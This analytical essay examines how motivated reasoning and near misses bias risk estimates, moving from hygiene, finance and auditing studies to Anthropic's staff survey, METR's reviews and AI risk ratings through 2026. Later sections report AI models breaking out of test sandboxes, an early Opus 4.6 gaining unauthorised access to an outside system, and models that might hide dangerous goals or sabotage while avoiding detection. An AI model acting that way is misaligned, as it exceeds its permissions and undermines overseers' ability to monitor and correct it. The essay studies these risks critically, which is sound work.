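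In *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for industrial hygienists, Sandman (2014) uses this difference to explain why safety professionals and other workers disagree about near misses. The professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident, so they take more near misses as a sign that more accidents are coming. Other workers don't know the ratio. If they have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, they reasonably conclude that the tank is hard to explode. This explanation doesn't require either group to be irrational, though Sandman says he has found no study that tests it.

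The first damaged O-ring was alarming because the designers had expected no damage. Once damage was common, each further safe landing was weak evidence that it was rarely fatal, just as a quiet period is weak evidence against a hidden flaw. Twenty near misses of the kind in the table's bottom row would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.8%, but this assumes that the next flight is like the earlier ones. Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot. Erosion varied from flight to flight and nobody understood why, so the next flight might differ in a way that mattered. Challenger launched on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and cold makes rubber less able to spring back and seal a gap.

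Hindsight makes near misses harder to interpret. After an accident, investigators look for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, but Sandman points out that they rarely check whether similar equipment that never failed had just as many warnings. Ignoring near misses also distorts the record. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* notes that if analysts count only successes and failures, a programme with many narrow escapes can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single uncharacteristic failure.

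An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and does no damage is a near miss of this kind. If the developer believed that its agents never broke out, it should raise its estimate of the risk sharply. If it already knew that they often did, it should lower its estimate a little after one more harmless escape, unless the next agent is more capable than the last. New models usually are more capable, so a developer can seldom treat past escapes as repeated trials of the same thing.

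### How people judge a lucky escape

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people recognise luck by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, others to a near miss, and others to a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Yet only chance separates a near miss from a failure, so a manager who takes a reckless risk and gets away with it would keep a good reputation.

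In the next studies, participants made the decisions themselves. They operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how to use it, with estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. The students among them were paid according to how they did. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only some participants read a final paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more willing to choose the risky option.

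That choice could be correct, because near misses are sometimes reassuring. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants were not simply updating by Bayes' rule. The participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of safety comes from quick association and the probability estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other.

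This complicates the distinction between what people believe and what they say. An evaluator at an AI company might sincerely state the same 1% risk before and after a near miss, yet become readier to approve a launch. Comparing her two estimates would not reveal the change. An outsider who saw only the launch might think the company had decided to tolerate more risk, when in fact 1% had come to feel smaller.

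The effect also seems to occur without a motive. The people who rated the manager had nothing to gain from thinking well of him, and NASA staff made the same mistake as students. Both groups appear to have treated a good outcome as a sign of good judgement, much as Kieren and Weber's participants treated a small gain as a sign of a good asset. People at an AI developer who do have something to gain could make the mistake both for this reason and because of their motive.

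Later experiments showed that the description of a near miss matters. Tinsley and colleagues' 2012 studies included hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their abstract, where they report that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. According to Sandman, people take far fewer precautions after hearing an account that stresses how well those involved coped, but an account that stresses luck leaves them about as cautious as people who heard of no near miss. So the frightening version only cancels the false reassurance, even when the near miss is a good reason for extra care. An incident report with the sentence "our safeguards limited the damage" may have the opposite effect from the one its author intended.

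Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no sign that the false alarm had made people less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran arrived later that year.

There is also some evidence that organisations can get better at noticing near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of problems during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised the importance of the project, and when they emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. This is only a correlation, and leaders may talk more about safety when a programme is in trouble and there are more near misses to find. But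 if their emphasis did help staff notice near misses, a rise in reported near misses at an AI developer could mean that its staff are looking harder, not that its systems have become more dangerous.

### Bankers who bought houses

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had known American house prices would crash and had kept selling mortgage investments anyway. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by studying how mid-level managers in securitisation bought and sold their own homes. Securitisation is the business of bundling loans such as mortgages and selling investors the right to the repayments. A manager who privately expected a crash would have had good reason to sell a house between 2004 and 2006, or at least to avoid buying a bigger one. The researchers compared the managers' transactions with those of people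 who had no special knowledge of housing, including stock analysts who covered other industries.

The average manager neither timed the market nor acted cautiously, and some groups aggressively increased their exposure to housing. In a preliminary draft from April 2012, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also report that real estate lawyers, who knew the market but did not work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers did. The crash was therefore at least partly foreseeable to people outside the business.

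This study distinguishes what people believed from what they said better than the shuttle evidence does. A manager who might mislead clients about mortgages would still have no reason to overpay for her own house. But the study cannot rule out that managers were moderately worried. A manager who saw a 20% chance that prices would fall by 30%, and otherwise expected them to stay level, would expect to lose 6% by keeping her house. Selling it and moving could easily cost that much. However, moving costs cannot explain why some managers bought more property.

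A securitisation manager's beliefs about her own house are not quite the same as her beliefs about the mortgages she packaged. She could have thought that some of those mortgages were bad without expecting house prices in general to fall. According to an earlier summary of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that, if securitisation led to careless checks on borrowers, the average manager did not expect this to cause trouble in the wider housing market.

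The study also doesn't show where the optimism came from. The managers may have talked themselves into it because their work depended on it. Or people who already thought housing was a safe investment may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgage finance, in which case their beliefs didn't have to change. Similarly, AI developers' staff could be more optimistic about deployment than outsiders simply because many pessimists never applied or have already left.

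A similar test is hard to devise for AI developers. An employee who sells shares may expect the company to do badly, or may just want to buy a house. If she fears a worldwide catastrophe, selling will not protect her from it. And if she thinks a deployment will mainly harm strangers, she has nothing of her own to protect.

### Auditors who believed their own figures

Companies pay the auditors who check whether their accounts are accurate. Employees of an AI developer who assess its model are in a similar position, but they are even less independent because they don't work for an outside firm.

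In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people who played the part of auditors. The participants' judgements favoured the side they were working for, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements also matched their public ones. If they had only been trying to please the client, their private judgements should have been closer to a neutral figure. The researchers conclude that the participants believed their biased assessments.

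In an earlier theory of real auditors, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) reach a similar conclusion. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* describes "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals so gradually that they are often unaware of it. If this is right, asking an evaluator whether she is objective will reveal little, since a biased evaluator would honestly answer yes.

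These findings seem to conflict with Barron's experiment, in which people who stood to win £10 still updated correctly. The difference may be that Barron's participants knew the probabilities, whereas an auditor has to weigh many facts of uncertain importance and can favour some of them. Affiliation with one side may also influence people in a way that a small prize does not. On both points, an AI developer's evaluators are more like the auditors than like Barron's participants. However, someone who plays an auditor for an hour, unlike an evaluator, has no professional reputation to protect and no long acquaintance with the client.

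Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein looked at when this kind of bias forms. In experiments they reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), pairs of people read the same file about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. One person represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before the two tried to agree on a settlement, each privately predicted how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those representing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than those representing the driver.

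Some pairs learned their sides before reading the file, while others learned them only after reading it and making their predictions. The predictions were much closer together in the pairs who learned late, and only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who learned early.

People who learned their side only after making their predictions could not have favoured it in their figures. Babcock and Loewenstein explain the wider gap among the others by arguing that people who know their side notice and remember the facts that help it. The settlements fit this explanation. Everyone had a side by the time the bargaining began, but those who had read the file before learning theirs reached agreement far more often. This is not proof, because they had also committed themselves to a prediction before learning their side, which may have kept their demands moderate. The predictions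 were private and accuracy earned a bonus, so the people who leaned towards their own side probably believed their figures. However, they were judging a stranger's lawsuit, not their own work.

An AI developer's staff always know their side before they see the evidence. They often also choose which tests to run, so their side can influence which evidence is collected as well as how they interpret it. They could come closest to the position of the pairs who learned their sides late by reading test results and recording a judgement before learning whether the model was their own company's or a rival's. That would be possible for a standard test, but not for most of a risk report, because its detailed descriptions of the company's safeguards would reveal whose model it was.

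## Staff surveys as evidence of risk at AI developers

In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff how close its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was to doing a junior colleague's job. Their answers became the main evidence for the published judgements that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research and that the risk of automated research leading to a catastrophe was "very low". The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic published many of the figures and METR, the evaluation organisation, saw the questions. But it is one survey with no control group, so it can show how a developer's survey might bias an estimate, not how much this one did.

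Anthropic is concerned about a catastrophe that begins when AI models do nearly all the work of research. Progress in weapons or in AI itself could then become fast enough to upset the balance of power, or models with dangerous goals could gain access to new technology. Anthropic watches for the automation of AI research as an early sign, since it knows that field best. Its threshold is a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

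### Tests that stopped reassuring

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this threshold out, since a low score would have more or less shown that a model was not ready to replace a researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on a suite of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cutoff below which Anthropic would have ruled the threshold out. In another test, the model made a piece of low-level code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. The model fell short on a few tests, including the harder part of a task to write a compiler.

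The high scores were evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, even though most of these tests, as Anthropic wrote, no longer gave useful evidence for ruling that out. If a low score would have lowered the estimate, a high score has to raise it. Suppose a team puts the chance that its model crosses the threshold at 10%. If a model above the threshold would certainly pass the tests and a model below it would pass half the time, a pass doubles the odds and raises the estimate to about 18%.

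Anthropic seems to have accepted something like this. It described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that near-future models would probably cross the threshold. Its own records offered some reassurance, because Opus 4.6 had failed at many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward, but Anthropic wrote that its finding rested mainly on the survey. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards, but responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

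### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked staff whether improved scaffolding and tools had a better than even chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the more alarming answers. Several had given other survey responses that were hard to reconcile with those answers, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or saying that it had barely raised their own productivity. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or rated the model's abilities lower on reflection. The company expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future.

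Anthropic's risk report, published the same month, gave only the final result, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It referred readers to the system card, where the five initial answers appear. METR later learned from Anthropic that the final result was not quite right. One of the five had never directly said that the model did not meet the threshold, but Anthropic had counted that person as saying so because the person "was clearly answering something different".

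| | First answers | Result implied by Anthropic's risk report | METR's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic may have been right that this person had answered a different question. If so, the first answer was not evidence either way about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the person should have been left out of the count rather than counted as saying it had not.

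Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whereas this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate what the model can do across the company. It also acknowledged that people who have used a model less know less about what it can do. Either choice is defensible. But respondents reported smaller productivity gains than in the earlier surveys, and because the sample changed, it is impossible to say how much of that difference came from the model.

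Sixteen people is also a small group. Even if they had been randomly chosen from the technical staff and had all answered "unlikely" from the start, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that result very surprising. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI tools at work. With a unanimous answer from a random sample of that size, the upper limit on disagreement would fall from 17% to below 1%.

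Anthropic had not decided beforehand what result would reverse its finding. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model above the threshold to receive many positive answers, across most or all kinds of work. Five positive answers out of 16 might not have been enough to change the finding. The follow-up conversations may therefore have affected how unanimous the finding looked more than the finding itself.

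### METR's criticisms

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts its objections by severity. A "critical" issue is likely to affect the main conclusion, a "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a "minor" issue is very unlikely to change it. METR found no critical issues.

| METR's objection | Severity |
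|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effects on their own work badly | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a reassuring one | Significant |
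| The title and wording of the survey may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers | Minor |
| There were only 16 responses | Minor |
| The risk report left out the word "modest", which the survey had used of the improvements in scaffolding | Minor |

METR wrote two versions of the review. In the second, it dropped the objections about the missing answer and the word "modest" because it expected Anthropic to correct both.

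The first objection in the table is the most damaging to the survey as evidence. All 16 respondents would have chosen "unlikely" whether they each thought the chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher was 40% or 1%, so their unanimous answer does not help to distinguish between the two. It could help to distinguish 40% from 60%, but Anthropic needed to show that the chance was far below 40%.

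If the model had a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers, the chance of catastrophe would be lower, since much else would have to go wrong first. But Anthropic had based its "very low" rating on the model's limited abilities and had made no separate argument about those later steps. METR recommended that the survey offer an answer such as "under 1%" or let people write in any percentage.

Anthropic had told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. That phrase mentions both possibilities, and METR did not think it wrong to state the purpose, which weakens the complaint about wording. The table heading that introduced the most important question was more leading. In it, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect to see them would have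 had to contradict the form. METR thought that this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do, but nobody has tested how the same staff would have answered under a neutral heading.

Two of the objections concern what Anthropic inferred from the survey, and would apply even if every answer had been perfect. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, without comparing how close AI was to automating each field. METR thought this inference was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI systems might run experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of research. Such systems could not replace every researcher, but they might make progress dangerously fast.

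### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's doubts about staff judgement came partly from its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In the best-known trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use AI.

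The slowdown result is out of date, since it comes from the tools of early 2025. It still matters for staff surveys because the developers had just done the work and wrongly believed the tools had sped them up. Their task was also much easier than that of Anthropic's respondents, who had to predict what other people's improvements to the tools would make possible within three months. METR was especially doubtful about such predictions from people who had not spent much time with the model. That doubt seems reasonable, since in the low-level code test a change of scaffold alone more than doubled what Opus 4.6 achieved.

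The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was further from replacing a researcher than they thought, and they overestimated the danger rather than underestimating it. Respondents' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Applying the developers' error in proportion would reduce that median to about 34%. This figure is only an illustration, because the people and tools were different, but it shows how enthusiasm for a product can make a risk estimate too high when the risk comes from the product being capable.

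It is hard to say which answer respondents would have wanted to be true. An employee who is proud of the model might like to think that it is nearly as good as a colleague. Another might dislike the thought that it could take a colleague's job, or eventually her own. Anthropic reported respondents' criticisms of the model, such as a lack of taste in finding simple solutions, but not how they would feel if it improved. Without knowing that, an outsider cannot tell a motivated answer from an honest mistake.

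### Asking only the alarmed

METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. Anthropic shared only summaries of these conversations, but METR had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone. However, following up only with employees who gave one kind of answer biases the count even if nobody pressures them.

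Suppose all 16 people are undecided. On any given day, each has a 5 in 16 chance of saying "likely" and otherwise says "unlikely". The company asks everyone once, and five say "likely". It then asks those five again on another day, in a neutral way.

| | People expected to say "likely" |
|---|---|
| First answers | 5 |
| After asking only those five again | 1.6 |
| After asking all 16 again | 5 |

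In this example, the number of alarmed staff falls by about two thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The total falls because only the alarmed staff were asked again. If everyone had been, an average of about 3.4 of the eleven who first said "unlikely" would have become alarmed, bringing the total back to five. The chance that all five alarmed people switch is about 15%, and the chance that at least four do is about 50%. Indecision alone could therefore have produced something close to what happened at Anthropic.

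Misreading the question has a milder effect. Suppose four of the 16 think "likely", 12 think "unlikely", and a quarter of each group misunderstand the question and choose the wrong answer. Six people then answer "likely" at first, and three of them mean it. Careful follow-up with those six corrects the three mistakes. But nobody follows up with the fourth person who thinks "likely", because that person answered "unlikely" by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four.

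That is still closer to the truth than the original six. If misreading had been the only explanation at Anthropic, a final count of zero would have been fairly reassuring, because several worried people are unlikely to have all misread the question in the same direction. Anthropic mentioned both misreading and second thoughts but did not report how many of the five gave each explanation, so it is not clear which example is closer to what happened.

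In both examples, the follow-up can only lower the number of alarming answers. Some of Anthropic's eleven might have had a harder threshold in mind than the one in the question, contradicted themselves, or become less confident if asked to reflect. At least one respondent reported a 700% productivity gain, which would be odd alongside a firm "unlikely", but Anthropic did not report how that person answered the main question.

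Anthropic can fairly reply that checking contradictory answers is good practice, and that it got in touch because of the contradictions, not because the answers were alarming. But it contacted all five respondents, when only several of them had given contradictory answers. Contacting everyone who had contradicted themselves, whichever way they had answered, would have avoided most of the bias.

METR rated this objection as minor. That seems about right for the conclusion that the model could not yet replace a researcher, but too lenient for the claim that nobody on the staff thought it could. The people who checked may not have noticed any difference, since each of the five conversations could have been fair.

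### What Anthropic had to lose

A finding that the model was above the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's obligations, which weakens the suspicion that the company wanted the reassuring result in order to launch. Under the policy that applied to the launch, a model above the threshold needed a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had in place for Opus 4.6, and a written argument about how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

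Anthropic wrote that argument anyway. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published shortly after the launch, quotes the company's earlier promise to produce such reports for all its most advanced models, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what they could do. A company that has decided to do the extra work either way has less reason to bias its answer. Anthropic might still have preferred not to announce that its product could replace its own junior researchers, but no published evidence shows that this preference influenced the result.

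METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that the main evidence for limits on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was again a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Both documents therefore shared a weakness, and a reader who took the second as independent support for the first would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

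### Agreement for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed with the "very low" rating. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shown it an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR counted as meaningful further evidence. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of its objections critical.

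Part of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the rating in February. The evidence is a reason to think the rating was correct, but not that the survey justified it. Judging the survey by how the model turned out would repeat the mistake of Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who gave a manager credit for avoiding failure by luck.

METR had a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic and discloses that Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto the review altogether. Anthropic did neither, though METR had sent it a list of disagreements and a draft several weeks before publication.

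A veto can bias the public record in the same way as one-sided follow-up, even if a company never uses it dishonestly. If a company allows the reviews that agree with its conclusion and blocks some that disagree, readers see more agreement than there was. Anthropic allowed a review this critical to be published, which is evidence that it was not using the veto to suppress criticism. But the review endorsed Anthropic's conclusion, so it did not test whether the company would allow one that rejected it. The best safeguard was that Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what happened to it.

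METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future. For a separate report on risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let the companies decide which of their private evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control.

### From replacing researchers to speeding them up

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, summarised in a news item on the share-trading platform Webull, addressed more directly whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The company thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements in the models. It rated the risk from automated research as "low".

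This judgement and the survey result could both be true, although they look inconsistent. In February the median respondent had said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and Anthropic's later models were more capable. But if half the time in a project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doubling everyone's speed on the other half makes the whole project only a third faster. The respondents may also have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did.

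The danger of automation depends more directly on how much AI speeds up research as a whole than on whether a model could take over one junior job. The overall speedup is also harder to observe. An employee can watch a model attempt a colleague's work, but Anthropic can only estimate how fast it would do the same research without AI. It has little to check that estimate against, which leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking.

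### Is a safety case motivated reasoning?

A staff survey can in principle find evidence of either high or low risk, but a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. A company that writes a safety case for its own system can therefore be accused of motivated reasoning.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, do much to support the charge of motivated belief updating, though their position is milder. They believe developers have "inevitable blindspots" when they assess their own systems. They propose appointing challengers, inside and outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning and so counter any biases in the teams that built the system and wrote the safety case. They want developers to keep writing safety cases and to test them harder.

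Figures from Barrett and colleagues show how a slight bias could distort a safety case. They analysed a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component. If an unbiased writer were 98% confident in each, her confidence in the overall claim would be only 87%. A colleague who overestimated each component by 1.3 percentage points would arrive at 95%, and a reviewer would struggle to fault any single estimate. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result assumes the components are independent and all necessary. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim might be more robust.

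People can argue for a conclusion without believing it, as a defence lawyer does when she writes a persuasive brief for a client she thinks is guilty. Whether safety cases distort risk estimates depends on whether their writers come to believe their own arguments, and the experiments on auditors and lawsuits suggest that people often do. Unlike the participants in those experiments, staff may spend months on a safety case, which gives them more time to persuade themselves but also more chance to find facts that don't fit their argument.

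In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes helping to write Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. His team had expected to rest the report on three largely independent arguments: the model would be too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, it would have no intention of doing so, and the company would catch it if it tried. None held up well enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team could not rule out that it might occasionally behave badly in unusual circumstances, and Anthropic lacked some of the infrastructure it would need to be sure of catching it. The team instead examined nine routes to catastrophe one at a time.

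While writing the report, the team also found problems that nobody had been looking for, including a weakness in file permissions that mattered for two or three of the nine routes. It found them by asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something strange, who would notice, and how quickly they would respond. A team that only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to ask so many people.

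A written case also gives critics specific claims to dispute. METR could object to how Anthropic had counted the missing answer only because the company had published a specific claim and then shared details of the survey. If the chief executive had just announced that the risk was very low, any wishful thinking behind the announcement would have been much harder to find. For the pilot report, METR and a separate team at Anthropic each wrote a critique, much as Barrett and colleagues recommend. Both disagreed with some of the details but accepted the conclusion.

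One critic, thezvi, complains that in its August 2026 report Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, had not used its power to request an outside review of the report. A writer can reasonably concede a small point and keep the conclusion, but one who concedes objection after objection without ever changing the estimate is treating each as if its likelihood ratio were one.

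Bowman's account leaves open whether motivation affected his team's estimate of the risk. The team changed its argument a great deal but still concluded that the risk was very low. That may well have been correct, and two sets of critics thought so. But the work took about six months, and Opus 4 was in public use for most of that time. Concluding that the risk was higher would have meant admitting that Anthropic had exposed the public to it since the launch.

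## How published risk ratings moved with quiet months and incidents

Anthropic kept rating the risk of misalignment after Bowman's team settled on "very low". It usually gave reasons, so the ratings are a rough record of which news changed its estimate. Most appear in the company's own documents, such as *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the latest rating, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the argument behind it.

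| Date | Document and models | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues' pilot report: Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Probably no consistent dangerous goals, and too little skill for complex sabotage without detection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report: Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals in tests, and little ability to hide them |
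| April 2026 | Anthropic's update: Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Better behaved than earlier models, but much more capable and working more independently |
| August 2026 | Risk report, as described by The Next Web: Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low | Greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's system card: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Same as in August |
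| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's system card: Opus 5.5 | Low | Same as in August |
| November 2026 | System card, as described by Help Net Security: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Changes since the last assessment too small to overturn it |

The company's risk rating rose in April and August 2026 and never fell, which one would not expect if the company were persuading itself that the risk was low. But its models also became much more capable that year, so a correct rating might have risen faster.

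In September, Anthropic described "low" alignment risk as a change from "very low", even though its June system card had already called the risk "low" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An outsider cannot tell whether the June wording reflected a separate judgement or was just imprecise.

OpenAI's best-known findings of 2026 concerned a capability rather than a risk rating. In August it slowed the release of its model Astra because, as Axios reported, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. eWeek later reported that the company's models had reached that level. A company that "cannot rule out" something might think it 5% or 95% likely, so we can't tell from these two reports how much OpenAI's estimate changed.

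### What weeks of public use can show

In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident in this because the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

Those weeks are good evidence about abilities that users would notice, because people try to get as much as they can out of a new model and many of them publish what they achieve. Suppose METR had seen a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 had a dangerous ability METR's tests had missed, and an 80% chance that users would have demonstrated such an ability within those weeks if it existed. The lack of any demonstration would then lower the estimate to 2.2%. If the worry was instead a hidden tendency towards sabotage, with a 2% chance of showing in that time, the estimate would fall only to 9.8%.

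METR did not say how much of its confidence came from each. One of its two main objections was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and weeks of public use provided some. The other was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. Public use helps a little with this too, since a model working for real customers has less reason to suspect a test.

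Anthropic's argument from its earlier models also relies on a lack of observed incidents. In April the company conceded that a model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, in which case good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of good goals. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see less careful misbehaviour along the way.

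METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. Suppose a team puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and thinks 80% of dangerous models would be clumsy at hiding it, with a 60% chance of being detected in a given period, while 20% would be careful, with a 2% chance. One quiet period lowers the team's estimate to 2.6% but raises careful models' share of the remaining risk from 20% to 38%. Further quiet periods rule out more of the clumsy cases, until nearly all the remaining risk comes from careful models, which quiet periods do little to rule out.

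A model's good record is also weaker evidence about its successor. Anthropic gave its earlier models' record less weight when assessing Mythos Preview, because capability had increased more since Opus 4.6 than between previous releases. METR thought that even the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was too big for the older model's behaviour to be strongly reassuring.

### An incident that nobody had noticed

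In January 2026, before either the "very low" rating or METR's review, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not find out until August. METR's sentence about public deployment was still accurate because the incident happened in a test, but the late discovery shows that a lack of known incidents was weak evidence of low risk at the time.

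Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the delay. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these while gathering material for METR and found the fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

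That result is much stronger evidence than the earlier lack of reports, because it came from an actual search. If the wider search caught only half of all such incidents, it would have had a 6% chance of finding all four, so it probably catches more than half. However, the four incidents were alike. They all happened in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search could be good at finding incidents of this kind and still miss misbehaviour that leaves no trace of internet access.

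Anthropic often discovered problems after prompting from outside the company. Events at OpenAI prompted its first search, and its work with METR led it to find the missed records. In April, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. Anthropic closed that route the day it received the tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. A risk estimate that relies on the company noticing its own problems should allow for this.

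### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic raised its risk estimate after its longest period without alarms from its biological filters, which block a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that reviewers would have checked. The lack of alarms therefore could not show whether anyone had misused the models.

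Anthropic later gathered evidence by having the model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses.

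Thirty conversations is a small sample. If 5% of the 378 had involved real misuse, a random 30 would have missed every case about one time in five. The search also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful conversations.

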